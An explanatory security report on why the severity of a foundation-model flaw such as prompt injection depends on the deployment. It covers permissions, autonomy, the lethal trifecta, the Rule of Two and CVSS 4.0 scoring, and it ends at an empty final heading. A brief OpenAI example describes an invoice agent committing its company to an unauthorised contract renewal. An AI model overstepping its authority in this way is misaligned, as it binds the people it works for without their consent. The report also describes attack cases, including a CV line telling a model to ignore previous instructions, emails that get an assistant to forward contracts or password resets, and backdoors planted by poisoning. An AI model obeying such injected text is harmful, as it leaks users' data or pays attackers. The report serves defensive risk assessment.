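# How the severity of a foundation-model flaw depends on where the model is deployed

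## One model weakness in many products

A foundation model is a large, general-purpose AI model that developers use to build many products. The same model may answer questions in a public chat window, sort a law firm's mail and write code for a bank. A weakness in the model is present in all of these products, but the damage it can do differs greatly between them. This makes its severity hard to state, because security teams are used to rating a flaw in a particular product.

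A taxonomy of attacks on AI by NIST (2025), the US standards agency, describes how different organisations share the work behind such products. One may collect the data, another train the model, and others host it or build applications on it. Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can download and change them. Others keep the model on their own servers and offer access to it. NIST warns that in both cases a model's vulnerabilities can reach a wide range of applications and users, and that each application can add its own risks, for instance by exposing data that the model itself never held.

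From here on, this report uses one weakness as its example: the model obeys instructions hidden in text it reads. Text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions is called prompt injection. It is direct when the attacker types the text into the product, and indirect when the text arrives in content the model reads, such as a web page or an email. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C describes a recruiter who uses a model to score job applicants' CVs. An applicant with no access to the recruiter's system hides a line in a CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate.

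In SQL injection, an older attack that looks similar, the attacker types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which stop the database from treating the form's contents as commands. David C argues that language models have no equivalent. The developer's instructions, the user's request and the applicant's CV all reach the model as one run of text, from which it predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word). Nothing in that process separates commands from data. Developers can reduce the risk by training a model to give less weight to commands inside documents, or by labelling the documents as data, but David C doubts that anyone will ever remove the weakness completely.

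According to *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*, a trade-press article from Help Net Security, attackers who get ten attempts at prompt injection succeed about half the time. If the attempts were independent, each would have roughly a 7% chance of success.

### The same weakness in a chat window, a mailbox and a payment system

Suppose one model with this weakness is used in three products. The first is a chat window where the model has no tools, which are functions it can call to do things like send mail or run code. A user pastes in a supplier's brochure and asks for a summary. The brochure contains an instruction, in white type on a white background, to leave out the product recall. The summary omits the recall, but the model cannot itself send, delete or buy anything, so what happens next is up to the reader. The result can still be bad. NIST describes how injected text could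 lead a chatbot to recommend fraudulent products or send its user to a fake log-in page.

The second product is a mail assistant that can read a private mailbox and send replies. Anyone who knows the address can now send the model text. A stranger could email it instructions to find the latest contract and send it back in a reply. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) points out that the inbox is both something the assistant has permission to read and a source of hostile instructions. NIST describes a worse attack, in which the message could instruct the model to send similar messages to everyone in the user's contact list, spreading from mailbox to mailbox as a worm.

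The third product is an agent, a deployment in which the model chooses and carries out actions through tools. It runs code on a company's server and pays the company's invoices. NIST describes agents as working in a loop in which the surrounding software turns the model's output into an action, then feeds the result back into the model's input for its next output. Hostile text can enter at any turn of the loop. For agents that write code, *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists code comments, documentation, tests, bug reports and build logs among the places where such text can hide. An instruction that would have spoiled a summary in the chat window could make this agent delete files or pay the attacker's invoice, possibly before anyone has checked the action.

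The second and third products differ in degree, since a mail assistant that sends replies without asking is already an agent. The differences are in their permissions (what their credentials allow their tools to read or change) and their autonomy (how far they act without a person approving each step). Exposure to untrusted input also varies. Agents that deal with the public receive more of it than agents confined to one organisation, according to the *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers.

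Natanzi and Tang put these differences into a definition. They describe a deployment as a set of six components,

S = (M, C, D, T, A, H),

where M is the model, C the way the product assembles the model's instructions and context, D the data it can reach, T its tools, A the authority delegated to it, and H the human oversight and the arrangements for responding to incidents. The three products above share M and differ in most of the rest. In a table of common deployments, Natanzi and Tang accordingly give a tool-free public chatbot a lower priority than a mail agent or a coding assistant with terminal access. The ranking is their own judgement, and they allow that the sensitivity of the setting or the quality of the controls could change it.

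### Severity, risk, and the public records of flaws

In this report, severity is a scoring system's rating of how easily an attacker can exploit a flaw and how bad the consequences would be. Risk combines severity with the likelihood that someone will exploit the flaw and the value of what is exposed in a particular deployment. If a press office and a team of merger lawyers run the same mail assistant with the same settings, both have the same flaw, but the lawyers face the greater risk.

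Natanzi and Tang write risk as R = f(E, F, I, D, O), where E is exposure, F is feasibility for the attacker, I is impact, D is the maturity of the defences, and O is observability, meaning whether the organisation could reconstruct an attack afterwards. They do not specify f, so the expression works as a checklist but can't be used to calculate risk.

The usual reference for known vulnerabilities is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), a public catalogue that gives each one an identifier. A CVE record describes the vulnerability, states its type or cause, and names at least one product that is or may be affected. The product's supplier often assigns the identifier. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), a weakness counts as a vulnerability when it occurs in a particular product and an attacker can use it to harm confidentiality, integrity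 or availability. A general tendency of language models doesn't fit this definition well until it appears in a specific product and version.

A record from November 2026 describes a weakness in the chat assistant of REMS, a monitoring product from the company OpsTree, in versions up to 1.0.0. A logged-in user could tell the assistant to ignore its rules, and it would then reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions its developer had written. The record lists no other direct consequence, only the risk that the leaked instructions could help someone prepare further attacks. The same kind of weakness could have much more serious consequences in a product with payment tools.

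The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) scores a flaw from 0 to 10 based on its characteristics. An assessor picks a value for each metric, such as whether an attacker needs an account, and a published method converts the resulting string of values, called a vector, into the score. FIRST, a US non-profit organisation, owns the system. The *Vulnerability Metrics* page of the US government's National Vulnerability Database states that "CVSS is not a measure of risk."

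### Three parties who may rate the same flaw

The developer of the base model tends to know the most about the weakness and the least about how the model is used. It has the weights and the training records, can run thousands of injection attempts against the model, and can retrain it. But it mostly can't see what tools other companies have connected to the model or what data they let it read, and if it has published the weights, it may not know who those companies are. The same is largely true of the developer of a framework, the shared software that product makers use to connect models to data and tools. It knows the code thoroughly but can only guess at the products that contain it.

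The maker of a product knows which tools the model can call, what permissions it has by default, and when the product asks for approval. But a maker who rents access to a model cannot inspect its weights, and the model may change without notice. Natanzi and Tang observe that many leading models are closed and "versioned silently". The maker also cannot know whether a given customer will connect the assistant to a test account or to the finance director's mailbox.

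The organisation that runs the product knows what the mailbox contains, how much the payment account can spend in a day and whether anyone reads the logs. It usually can't see the weights or the source code, so it has to rely on others to estimate how easily an attacker can hijack the model.

These roles can overlap. A bank that builds an agent for its own staff is both maker and operator. Surapani and colleagues use one category, the operator or deployer, for the organisation that selects the models and tools, sets the policies and supplies the credentials.

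CVSS assumes two parties, a vendor and a customer. Under FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide*, the vendor publishes a rating for a reasonable worst case, meaning the most harmful use that is still plausible, and the customer adjusts it for local conditions. In FIRST's specification, *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the local values default to the most severe setting until someone fills them in. The National Vulnerability Database leaves them unset because it assesses only a flaw's innate characteristics, so its published ratings omit what only the operator knows. A foundation model adds a third party upstream, the model's developer, whose customer is the product vendor. The developer's worst case has to cover products that do not exist yet.

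### Three kinds of flaw

Obedience to hidden instructions is a behaviour of the model itself, and no line of code contains it. It appears with some probability, whereas an ordinary bug appears every time the right conditions hold. Retraining can lower that probability. Product makers can also limit what a hijacked model can do, which reduces the consequences without removing the behaviour.

A bug in the software around the model is a more familiar problem. AI systems are software, as NIST notes, and they inherit the usual problems of software that depends on other people's components. Natanzi and Tang mention model files that run code as soon as a program loads them. The attacker does not have to manipulate the model, and the damage depends on the machine that loads the file. A supplier can normally fix such a bug in a numbered release, and customers can check which release they have.

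Attackers can sabotage a model before it reaches its users by tampering with its weights or training data. In data poisoning, an attacker plants material in the training set. NIST gives the example of attackers who buy expired web domains that a published dataset still links to and replace the pages. In model poisoning, the attacker offers a doctored model for others to build on. Either method can create a backdoor, so that the model behaves normally until a particular word or phrase appears in its input. NIST cites research in which backdoors survived both fine-tuning (further training for a specific use) and additional safety training. The CVE Program's rules allow, but do not require, its numbering authorities to treat a product modified in this way as a vulnerability.

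Real attacks often mix these kinds, and specialists disagree about where the fault lies even for plain prompt injection. David C places it in the technology, arguing that a language model cannot tell commands from data. *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, an entry in the Common Weakness Enumeration, a public catalogue of software weakness types, places it mainly in the product, in "the way these prompts are constructed". The entry also lists training as a stage at which the weakness can arise. By mid-November 2026, 29 CVE records referred to this entry. This is a poor count of the example weakness, because the catalogue's editors advise that indirect injection may belong under a different entry.

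This disagreement affects how flaws are counted. When products are vulnerable because they rely on another product's functions, the CVE Program's rules give each its own identifier if there is a secure way to use those functions. Otherwise, a single identifier covers them all. Someone who believes that careful design can make a mail assistant safe will therefore see a separate flaw in each vulnerable product, while someone who thinks the model cannot be fixed has grounds to see only one. Whether a model should have a CVE identifier at all is also disputed.

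### What the evidence has to separate

A developer could issue one severity rating for every product if a flaw's severity depended only on the model, but would have nothing useful to rate if it depended only on the deployment. Natanzi and Tang give more weight to the deployment. They write that tool access and delegated authority often predict risk better than model size does, but they offer this as a lesson from the literature and do not measure it.

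The expected loss from one hidden instruction is p × L, where p is the chance that the model follows it and L is the loss if it does. A better-trained model lowers p in every product that uses it, while removing the payment tool lowers L in one product only. Because p and L are multiplied, neither accounts for a fixed share of the expected loss. Researchers can still measure the effect of changing one or the other by testing the same model in different deployments, or different models in the same deployment.

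Even then, the effects of the model and the deployment overlap. A filter in front of the model lowers p, though it is part of the deployment, and a public mailbox lets an attacker try as many times as they like. A more capable model may also raise L, because it can carry out longer and more complicated malicious instructions once it has accepted them.

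## How permissions and autonomy turn a model error into harm

The expression p × L combines everything that happens after a model follows a hidden instruction into a single event, but an attack on an agent has to pass through several steps. The hostile text must reach the model, the model must produce the output the attacker wants, and a tool must act on that output with the deployment's credentials (the accounts and keys that give it access to other systems). The action must then go unnoticed until it is too late to stop or reverse it.

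### From hostile text to a completed action

Suppose a stranger emails a company's mail assistant and asks for the latest contract. If the assistant reads only messages from people in the user's address book, the stranger's text never reaches the model. If the text reaches the model but the model doesn't follow the instruction, the user just sees an odd email, although a differently worded one may work later. If the model follows the instruction but has no tool for sending mail, its reply stays in the drafts folder with the contract attached, and the company loses nothing even though the model failed completely. If the assistant can send mail but needs approval, the outcome depends on whether the user reads the draft. If it can send mail without approval, the company can't get the contract back. An instruction to delete the contract might have done less damage, because the company could restore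 the file if it had a backup.

Nagaraja and Bahsi (2026), in *Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?*, map paths like this for a healthcare assistant. They divide each path into preconditions (what must already have gone wrong), execution (the attack itself) and final impact, and sort defences the same way. Stronger log-ins make the system harder to reach, guardrails on prompts make it harder to exploit, and narrower access to records limits the damage. In their diagrams, a defence makes a step harder but doesn't remove it.

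The difference matters when an attacker can try repeatedly. For one attempt, the chance of success is

q = r × p × a × u,

where r is the chance that the text reaches the model, p the chance that the model then follows it, a the chance that a tool carries out the instruction, and u the chance that nobody stops or reverses the action in time. If L now stands for the loss from a completed action, the expected loss per attempt is qL, and halving any of the four factors halves it. Over n independent attempts, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − q)^n. With q at 1%, a hundred emails give the attacker a 63% chance. A filter that cuts q to 0.1% reduces this to about 10%, but the attacker can get back to 63% by sending a thousand emails. If the assistant has no means of acting, a is zero, and it stays zero however many emails arrive.

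This is a reason to prefer restrictions that ordinary software enforces over defences that depend on the model's judgement. Natanzi and Tang's examples are read-only access, transaction limits and lists of permitted network destinations, and they advise never letting untrusted text directly authorise an outside action. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025), Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", is suspicious of products that supposedly catch 95% of attacks, because that rate is a failing grade in web security.

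### What the risk formula leaves open

Natanzi and Tang's six components of a deployment, S = (M, C, D, T, A, H), correspond fairly well to the factors in q and the loss L. The data (D) and context pipeline (C) affect r, the model (M) affects p, the tools (T) and delegated authority (A) affect a and L, and human oversight (H) affects u. Listing T and A separately helps because the same payment tool can run on a test account or on the company's main account.

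Their risk formula, R = f(E, F, I, D, O), where D is the maturity of the defences, is much less definite. Natanzi and Tang don't specify f, give scales or weights for the five inputs, or explain how to derive the inputs from the six components. The formula could add or multiply the inputs, and that choice can change which of two products ranks as riskier. For example, suppose that, on a scale from 1 to 5, a public chatbot has exposure 5 and impact 1, an internal agent has exposure 2 and impact 3, and everything else is equal. Adding exposure and impact ranks the chatbot higher, by 6 to 5, while multiplying them ranks the agent higher, also by 6 to 5. The inputs also overlap. A rule that someone must approve every payment is a mature defence, but it also lowers the impact of an attack, so an assessor could count it twice.

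Natanzi and Tang rate five of the seven common deployments in their table "high", so the table is too coarse to help much. But they conclude from it that risks are most urgent where a deployment combines untrusted content, private data and external actions.

### Confused deputies and least privilege

Security specialists call a program a confused deputy when someone can get it to misuse permissions that they don't have themselves. In *The Confused Deputy*, Norm Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates code into a form the machine can run, had permission to write in its home directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. Users could choose a file for its debugging output, and one user chose the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The compiler had permission to change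 that file, though the user did not, so it overwrote the billing records.

Hardy concluded that the compiler drew authority from two sources, its own licence and the user's, and could not keep them apart. Hardy proposed using a capability, a token that both identifies a file and grants permission to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and someone with no right to the billing file would not have a capability for it.

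The mail assistant is in the compiler's position because it can open a mailbox that the stranger cannot. David C's article for the NCSC suggests treating prompt injection as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". But the compiler's two kinds of request came from separate places in its code, whereas a language model receives the owner's words and the stranger's as one run of text. The Record, a news site, summarises the article as saying that the traditional fixes do not carry over to language models. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks* quotes David C's conclusion that a system whose security cannot tolerate the remaining risk may be a poor use for a language model.

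Natanzi and Tang are more hopeful because software outside the model can provide some of the protection. It can track who authorised each action and which untrusted text influenced it, and give the model a few narrow tools instead of access to the user's whole account. This would stop many attacks, though it helps less when the account's owner often does want old contracts sent to new contacts.

The older principle of least privilege limits what a confused deputy can do. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, a 1975 tutorial, Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that every program and user should have "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error, and leaves fewer programs to check when someone misuses a privilege. Under this principle, a mail assistant might be able to read only the current conversation, and a payment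 agent might have separate credentials for running code and for paying, with a list of approved payees. Saltzer and Schroeder treated a violation of their principles as a warning that a design needs careful review, but allowed that the violation might turn out to be unimportant.

It can be hard to express a job as a set of permissions. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) gives the example of an invoice agent that notices a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that invoices keep moving. The vendor and the amount may be within its permissions, but nobody has authorised it to commit the company to a new contract. No attacker is involved, and tighter account permissions might not have prevented the mistake. OpenAI recommends limiting authority to the task and requiring independent approval for new commitments.

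### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Willison's lethal trifecta is a test for one kind of harm, data theft. An agent is vulnerable if it has access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. The outgoing channel can be a web request, an image that loads from another server, or a link for the user to click, because a web address can carry stolen text. A chat window without tools could therefore leak a conversation if it displays images from any server. Removing any one condition prevents this kind of theft, and Willison thinks the outgoing channel is generally the easiest to give up.

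Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more kinds of harm. It lists three properties an agent may have: it can (A) process untrustworthy inputs, (B) access sensitive systems or private data, and (C) communicate externally or change state, for instance by altering a file or an account balance. Under the rule, an agent should have at most two of these within a session, and one that needs all three should not operate without supervision, such as human approval. Meta intends the rule to apply until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection.

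Meta's main example is a mail assistant that receives a spam message telling it to forward the contents of the inbox. Any one of three restrictions can stop the attack. The assistant could read mail only from trusted senders, so it would never see the message. It could run in a test environment with no real mail to steal. It could also be limited to writing to trusted recipients, or have a person check each draft before it is sent. An agent can also change its permissions during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then giving up its outgoing connection before it opens internal systems.

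Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, welcomed the rule because the trifecta covers only data theft. But he objected to Meta's diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that property B includes every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that do not matter for security. Meta also relabelled the pairs "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply is consistent, but it makes the rule depend heavily on what people classify as sensitive. A team might not consider its company's public social media account sensitive until a hijacked agent posted from it.

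Applied to the three products, the four ideas give these results:

| Product | Confused deputy | Least privilege | Lethal trifecta | Rule of Two |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window without tools | No delegated authority to misuse | No tools to remove | Incomplete, unless it holds private text and can load outside links or images | A, and B if the conversation is private |
| Mail assistant | A stranger borrows the owner's access | Fewer folders and recipients | Complete | A, B and C, so it needs supervision |
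| Agent that runs code and pays invoices | A supplier borrows the company's access | Separate credentials, approved payees | Complete if it can read private files | A, B and C, so it needs supervision |

The trifecta and the Rule of Two differ most clearly on a payment agent that reads invoices and pays them but has no private files. The trifecta is incomplete because the agent has no data to steal, yet a forged invoice could still take the company's money. Under the Rule of Two, the payment account is a sensitive system, so the agent has all three properties. Least privilege and the Rule of Two can also conflict. An assistant whose job is to search a mailbox and reply to anyone who writes may have exactly the permissions it needs and still be unsafe to leave unsupervised.

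### Permissions, autonomy, memory, reversibility and other agents

An agent's permissions limit how much damage it can do. OpenAI calls everything the agent can reach its "reachable surface" and the harm still possible after security controls its "effective blast radius." Each added tool also creates new combinations, because one tool's output could influence a call to another. Four tools make 12 such ordered pairs, and ten make 90. Most of these pairs are harmless, but a reviewer who checks each tool separately could miss one that lets a web page trigger an email.

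Autonomy can change severity even if permissions stay the same. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security firm Manifold Security found a flaw in Claude for Chrome, Anthropic's browser assistant. The flaw was in the software around the model, which accepted forged mouse clicks. The firm rated its severity high by default and critical once a user had turned on "Act without asking". OpenAI measures autonomy by the maximum completed effect, the most consequential thing an agent can finish before someone else has to make a decision. A person who approves each outgoing message can limit that effect, but cannot undo the agent's reading of a sensitive record, which might leak by another route. Approval also depends on people paying attention, and in an Anthropic study that Willison describes, only 13.6% of testers refused a clearly dangerous command.

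An agent with memory can store hostile text in one session and act on it in another. The Rule of Two does not cover this case because it counts properties within a single session. Suppose an agent browses the web on Monday without access to private data. On Tuesday it reads a private mailbox and sends replies, but takes in no new untrusted text. It has only two properties on each day. But if it remembers an instruction from Monday's web page, the attacker can use all three.

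Connections between agents can create the same problem. Natanzi and Tang note that a compromised agent can influence others through messages, shared memory or delegated tasks. An agent that can only browse the web may pass text to one that can only read and send internal mail, so an assessor who checks each separately could approve both and miss the risk they pose together. OpenAI also warns of cascading execution, in which repeated actions spread errors or run up costs.

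Whether someone can reverse an action depends partly on what it was. Natanzi and Tang list sending confidential information, deleting files, making financial transactions and triggering physical movement among the actions that are hard to undo. It also depends on when someone notices, since a company can't restore a deleted file from a backup kept for 30 days if it notices the deletion on day 31. Saltzer and Schroeder discuss the idea that a reliable record of a leak can sometimes replace prevention. A general who knows that an enemy has seen a battle plan can draw up another. Similarly, a company can change a password it knows was stolen, but it cannot make a leaked contract secret again. OWASP's draft scoring system, AIVSS, is an attempt to quantify agent characteristics of this kind.

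### Harm from answers and from narrow tools

A model without tools can still cause serious harm if a person acts on its answer. One of the three attack goals in Nagaraja and Bahsi's healthcare study is to interfere with medical procedures, which includes manipulating the guidance the assistant gives. If a clinician administers a false dose from the assistant, the person who should have caught the error instead acts on it, using their own authority where an agent would use a tool's credentials. Meta classes misinformation in an agent's response among the "lower consequence outcomes" of prompt injection, which is reasonable for a bad restaurant recommendation but not for a wrong dose that nobody checks.

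A narrow tool can also be more dangerous than a broad one. Willison imagines an email that tells an assistant to forward its owner's password-reset messages and then delete them. Even if the assistant could read and forward only those messages, an attacker could use it to take over many of the owner's accounts. A coding agent that can run any command in an isolated sandbox, with no private files or network connection, may be able to do less harm.

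Even a carefully limited tool can have a loophole. In ordinary Claude chat, the web-fetching tool could not open addresses the model had composed, but it could follow links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026 Willison described how Ayush Paul had used a site with links for each letter to make the model spell out a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on fetched pages.

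### What only measurement can settle

Structural reasoning can show that an outcome is impossible if a restriction works as intended, but it cannot show that the restriction has no loophole. Nor can it show how often a model follows hidden instructions, how often people notice a bad action, or whether successive defences fail independently. If the same wording fools both the model and a second model that checks its actions, multiplying their separate failure rates will underestimate how often both fail.

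Meta proposed the Rule of Two for models that cannot reliably refuse injected instructions, so the need for it also depends on how well models resist them in tests. In an evaluation Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 attacks succeeded against three of its models in the mode that checks their actions automatically. Willison wanted more independent confirmation. If such results held up against attackers who adapt to the defences, giving an agent all three properties would be much less dangerous.

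This reasoning also can't be used to rank a small, frequent harm against a large, rare one. For example, a chatbot might receive hostile text in a million conversations, with a 0.01% chance of a £10 loss in each, while an agent might receive a hundred forged invoices, with a 0.1% chance of paying £10,000 on each. Both would have an expected loss of £1,000. A tenfold error in estimating either probability would make one look ten times worse than the other, though their permissions had not changed.

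## What CVSS 4.0 can record about a deployment

CVSS has no metric for the tools an agent can call or for how far it acts without approval. An assessor has to express both through general metrics for how an attacker reaches a flaw and what the attack damages. Version 4.0, which FIRST released in November 2023, divides its metrics into four groups meant for different people to fill in.

### Who sets the values

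The Base metrics describe the features of a flaw that stay the same over time and across customers. Under FIRST's specification, the organisation that maintains the vulnerable system sets them, or a third party does so on its behalf. The maintainer may also supply Supplemental metrics, which add information but never change the score. The customer sets the Threat metrics, which describe what attackers are doing with the flaw, and the Environmental metrics, which describe the customer's installation.

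Published scores usually cover only the Base metrics, as those in the National Vulnerability Database do. The database's staff assume the worst about any details a supplier withholds, so a flaw with no published details scores 10.0. Since April 2026, NIST, which runs the database, has not routinely added its own score to a CVE record that already has one, so customers are more likely to see only the submitter's score.

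FIRST asks publishers to label a score with the metric groups used to calculate it. CVSS-B uses only the Base metrics, CVSS-BT uses Base and Threat metrics, CVSS-BE uses Base and Environmental metrics, and CVSS-BTE uses all three groups.

The Threat group has one metric, Exploit Maturity. Its value is Attacked if someone has reported attacks or if tools exist that make them easy, Proof-of-Concept if exploit code is public but nobody has reported an attack, and Unreported if there is neither. Until the customer chooses a value, the calculation assumes Attacked, which is pessimistic because FIRST's Consumer Implementation Guide estimates that only 3% to 5% of CVEs have known exploits.

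### The eleven Base metrics

| Metric | Values, most severe first | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | Network, Adjacent, Local, Physical | How close the attacker has to be |
| Attack Complexity (AC) | Low, High | Whether the attacker must get round a security measure or obtain a secret |
| Attack Requirements (AT) | None, Present | Whether success depends on other conditions, such as the timing of two processes |
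| Privileges Required (PR) | None, Low, High | What access the attacker needs beforehand |
| User Interaction (UI) | None, Passive, Active | Whether another person has to take part, unwittingly or by a deliberate act |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of the vulnerable system (VC, VI, VA) | High, Low, None | Harm to the system that contains the flaw |
| Confidentiality, integrity and availability of subsequent systems (SC, SI, SA) | High, Low, None | Harm to any other system |

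Confidentiality is about who can read information, integrity about who can change it, and availability about whether the system works. In an example from FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 User Guide* (2023), an attacker who deletes all of a website's files harms only integrity, because the web server is still running. An impact is High if the loss is total, or if it is partial but has direct and serious consequences. FIRST excludes financial losses, the number of customers affected and damage to reputation from CVSS. An agent that can pay out £100 and one that can pay out £1 million might therefore get the same vector, unless the assessor treats the smaller loss as a Low impact.

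Attack Vector depends on which program receives the hostile content. If a browser downloads a malicious document and a separate program opens it, a flaw in that program is scored Local, while a flaw in the browser is scored Network.

CVSS 4.0 has no separate metric for the chance p that a model follows a hidden instruction, so a model that follows it nine times in ten could get the same vector as one that follows it once in ten. Attack Complexity does not count the attempts an attacker needs. Attack Requirements covers some attacks that succeed only occasionally, but it has just two values.

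The CVSS 4.0 metric closest to human approval is User Interaction. FIRST's examples of Active interaction include accepting a prompt or security warning before an action goes ahead. But a vendor can't lower a Base score just because some customers use a safer setting. If an attack works only in one configuration, FIRST tells the assessor to assume that configuration. For example, if a stranger can exploit a mail assistant only after its owner turns off approval, the assessor would rate it with approval off.

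The last six metrics depend on where one system ends and another begins. FIRST defines a system as computing logic with a coherent function and a set of security policies. A database that serves only one smart speaker is part of the speaker. SQL injection through a web application usually harms only one system, because the application and its database share credentials. An attacker harms a subsequent system as well by breaking out of a virtual machine and reading files on the host computer, or by using a flaw in a website to interfere with visitors' browsers.

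FIRST also tells assessors to count only the outcomes they are confident an attacker can achieve. Suppose a flaw reveals an administrator's password. If the attacker is remote and the assessor doesn't know whether they can reach a log-in page, the assessor scores an impact on confidentiality only. If the attacker is already a user of the machine and can log in again as the administrator, the assessor scores the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability all as High.

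### The Environmental metrics

Each Base metric has a modified version that the customer can use to replace the vendor's value. If a vendor rates Attack Vector as Network but the customer keeps the system on an isolated network, the customer can set Modified Attack Vector (MAV) to Adjacent. Any metric the customer doesn't modify keeps the vendor's value.

FIRST suggests taking these values from the records companies already keep about their equipment. For example, a note that a server is behind a proxy is relevant to Modified Attack Vector, one about account settings to Modified Privileges Required (MPR), and one about a read-only file system to Modified Vulnerable System Integrity (MVI). For an agent, the equivalent records would be its tool list and the permissions of its credentials.

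The Environmental group also contains three security requirements, for confidentiality (CR), integrity (IR) and availability (AR). They record how much the vulnerable system matters to the organisation. A requirement is High if losing that property would probably have catastrophic effects on the organisation or people associated with it, Medium if the effects would be serious, and Low if they would be limited.

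FIRST's User Guide gives rules of thumb for choosing them:

- The confidentiality requirement follows the classification of the data, and encrypting stored data can lower it by one level. A system that stores unencrypted log-in details rates High, even if they are embedded in a script.
- The integrity requirement is High for systems that hold financial transactions, personal information or data used directly in health decisions. It is at least Medium if the data feeds business decisions.
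- The availability requirement is High if a system without full backup capacity has to be running again within 24 hours, Medium if it can wait up to five days, and Low if it can wait longer.

High is also the default, so the requirements can only lower a score. A company that records its payment system as vital gets the same score as one that records nothing.

Modified Subsequent System Integrity (MSI) and Modified Subsequent System Availability (MSA) have an extra value, Safety, which is more severe than High. It applies when exploiting the flaw could predictably cause at least a major injury to one person. A hospital could use it for the medical assistant in the previous section if a wrong dose might reach a patient. FIRST asks customers to set Safety even where the impact is already High.

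### The Supplemental metrics

| Metric | Values | What it records |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Present, Negligible | Whether exploitation could cause at least a major injury |
| Automatable | Yes, No | Whether an attacker can reliably automate every step, from finding targets to exploiting them |
| Provider Urgency | Red, Amber, Green, Clear | How urgent the supplier considers the flaw |
| Recovery | Automatic, User, Irrecoverable | How the system's services come back after an attack |
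| Value Density | Diffuse, Concentrated | How many resources the attacker gains from one success |
| Vulnerability Response Effort | Low, Moderate, High | How much work the quickest available response takes |

The supplemental metrics don't change the score. A worm that spreads between mailboxes would probably be Automatable, but the score is the same whether the vendor marks that metric Yes or No. The vendor's Safety rating doesn't affect the score either, but a customer can change the score by setting Modified Subsequent System Integrity (MSI) or Availability (MSA) to Safety.

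FIRST recommends reading the whole vector for this reason, and suggests that organisations handle some flaws separately, such as those that could injure people or cause permanent damage. Value Density would be useful for AI assistants, because FIRST rates a single email client as Diffuse and a central mail server as Concentrated. Recovery is less useful, because FIRST defines it by performance and availability, and a leaked contract may not affect either.

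Several companies in a supply chain may each give a Provider Urgency rating, but FIRST considers the last supplier before the customer to be best placed to give one. For a product built on a foundation model, that would normally be the product's maker.

### How a vector becomes a score

Once defaults have been filled in and Modified values have replaced the base values they override, the five metrics for how an attack works have 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 3 = 144 combinations. The impact metrics have 27 combinations for the vulnerable system and 48 for subsequent systems, where two of the metrics have Safety as an extra value. Exploit Maturity has three values, and the security requirements have 27 combinations. Multiplying these counts gives 15,116,544 vectors, far too many for experts to rank one by one.

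FIRST therefore sorted the vectors into 270 sets of roughly similar severity. It gave three levels to the combination of Attack Vector, Privileges Required and User Interaction, and two to the combination of Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements. Impacts on the vulnerable system, combined with the security requirements, have five levels. Impacts on subsequent systems have three, as does Exploit Maturity. Each set is one combination of these levels (3 × 2 × 5 × 3 × 3 = 270). Base metrics alone can reach only 36 of the sets, and the other 234 need information from the customer.

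Volunteers from the group that maintains CVSS then judged which of two sets was more severe. FIRST treated each comparison as a match and rated the sets with the Elo method, which rates chess players from their results. The larger the gap between two sets' Elo ratings, the more likely an expert is to judge the higher-rated set more severe.

To keep the severity bands from the previous version, FIRST asked the group, which had more than 30 members, where in this ranking to put the boundaries between Low, Medium, High and Critical. Only five members answered, and FIRST averaged their choices. It then grouped sets with similar Elo points until they fitted the 101 available scores, which are 0.0, 39 scores in the Low band, 30 in Medium, 20 in High and 11 in Critical.

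The last step adjusts scores within a set. The file *constants4.py* in the Debian Linux distribution lists the score of every set, and a calculator from FIRST and Red Hat (2023) makes the adjustment. The Consumer Implementation Guide's main example is a flaw that gives an attacker complete control of a network device, without an account or anyone's help. The flaw scores 9.3. Every metric in its vector, which begins CVSS:4.0/AV:N/AC:L, has its most severe value except the three for subsequent systems, which are None.

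Suppose an attacker can reach the device only from its console on one company's network, so the company sets MAV to Local. The vector moves into a set that scores 8.7. In MAV's group of metrics, it is one step below the most severe vector in the set, out of a possible four steps. The next set down in that group scores 7.0, and a quarter of the 1.7-point gap is 0.425. The calculator averages this with zeros for the three other groups that have a lower set, which gives 0.11. Subtracting that from 8.7 gives 8.59, which rounds to 8.6.

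A difference of a few tenths between two scores usually means little. FIRST intended the adjustments within a set to be no larger than the experts' uncertainty about the ranking, so the gap between 8.7 and 8.6 is not good evidence that one flaw is worse. The gap between 9.0 and 8.9 is no more informative, but it separates Critical from High, and a company that patches Critical flaws first will treat the two flaws differently. The scores come from a ranking, so an 8 does not mean twice as much harm as a 4.

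Larger differences can still depend on where the assessor draws the boundary between an assistant and the services it uses, which is debatable. The example flaw would score 7.9 if it gave the attacker complete control of other systems but did no harm to the device itself, and 10.0 if it also harmed the device. Moving the boundary can therefore change the score by more than a point, even though the attacker can do exactly the same things.

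### The firewall example

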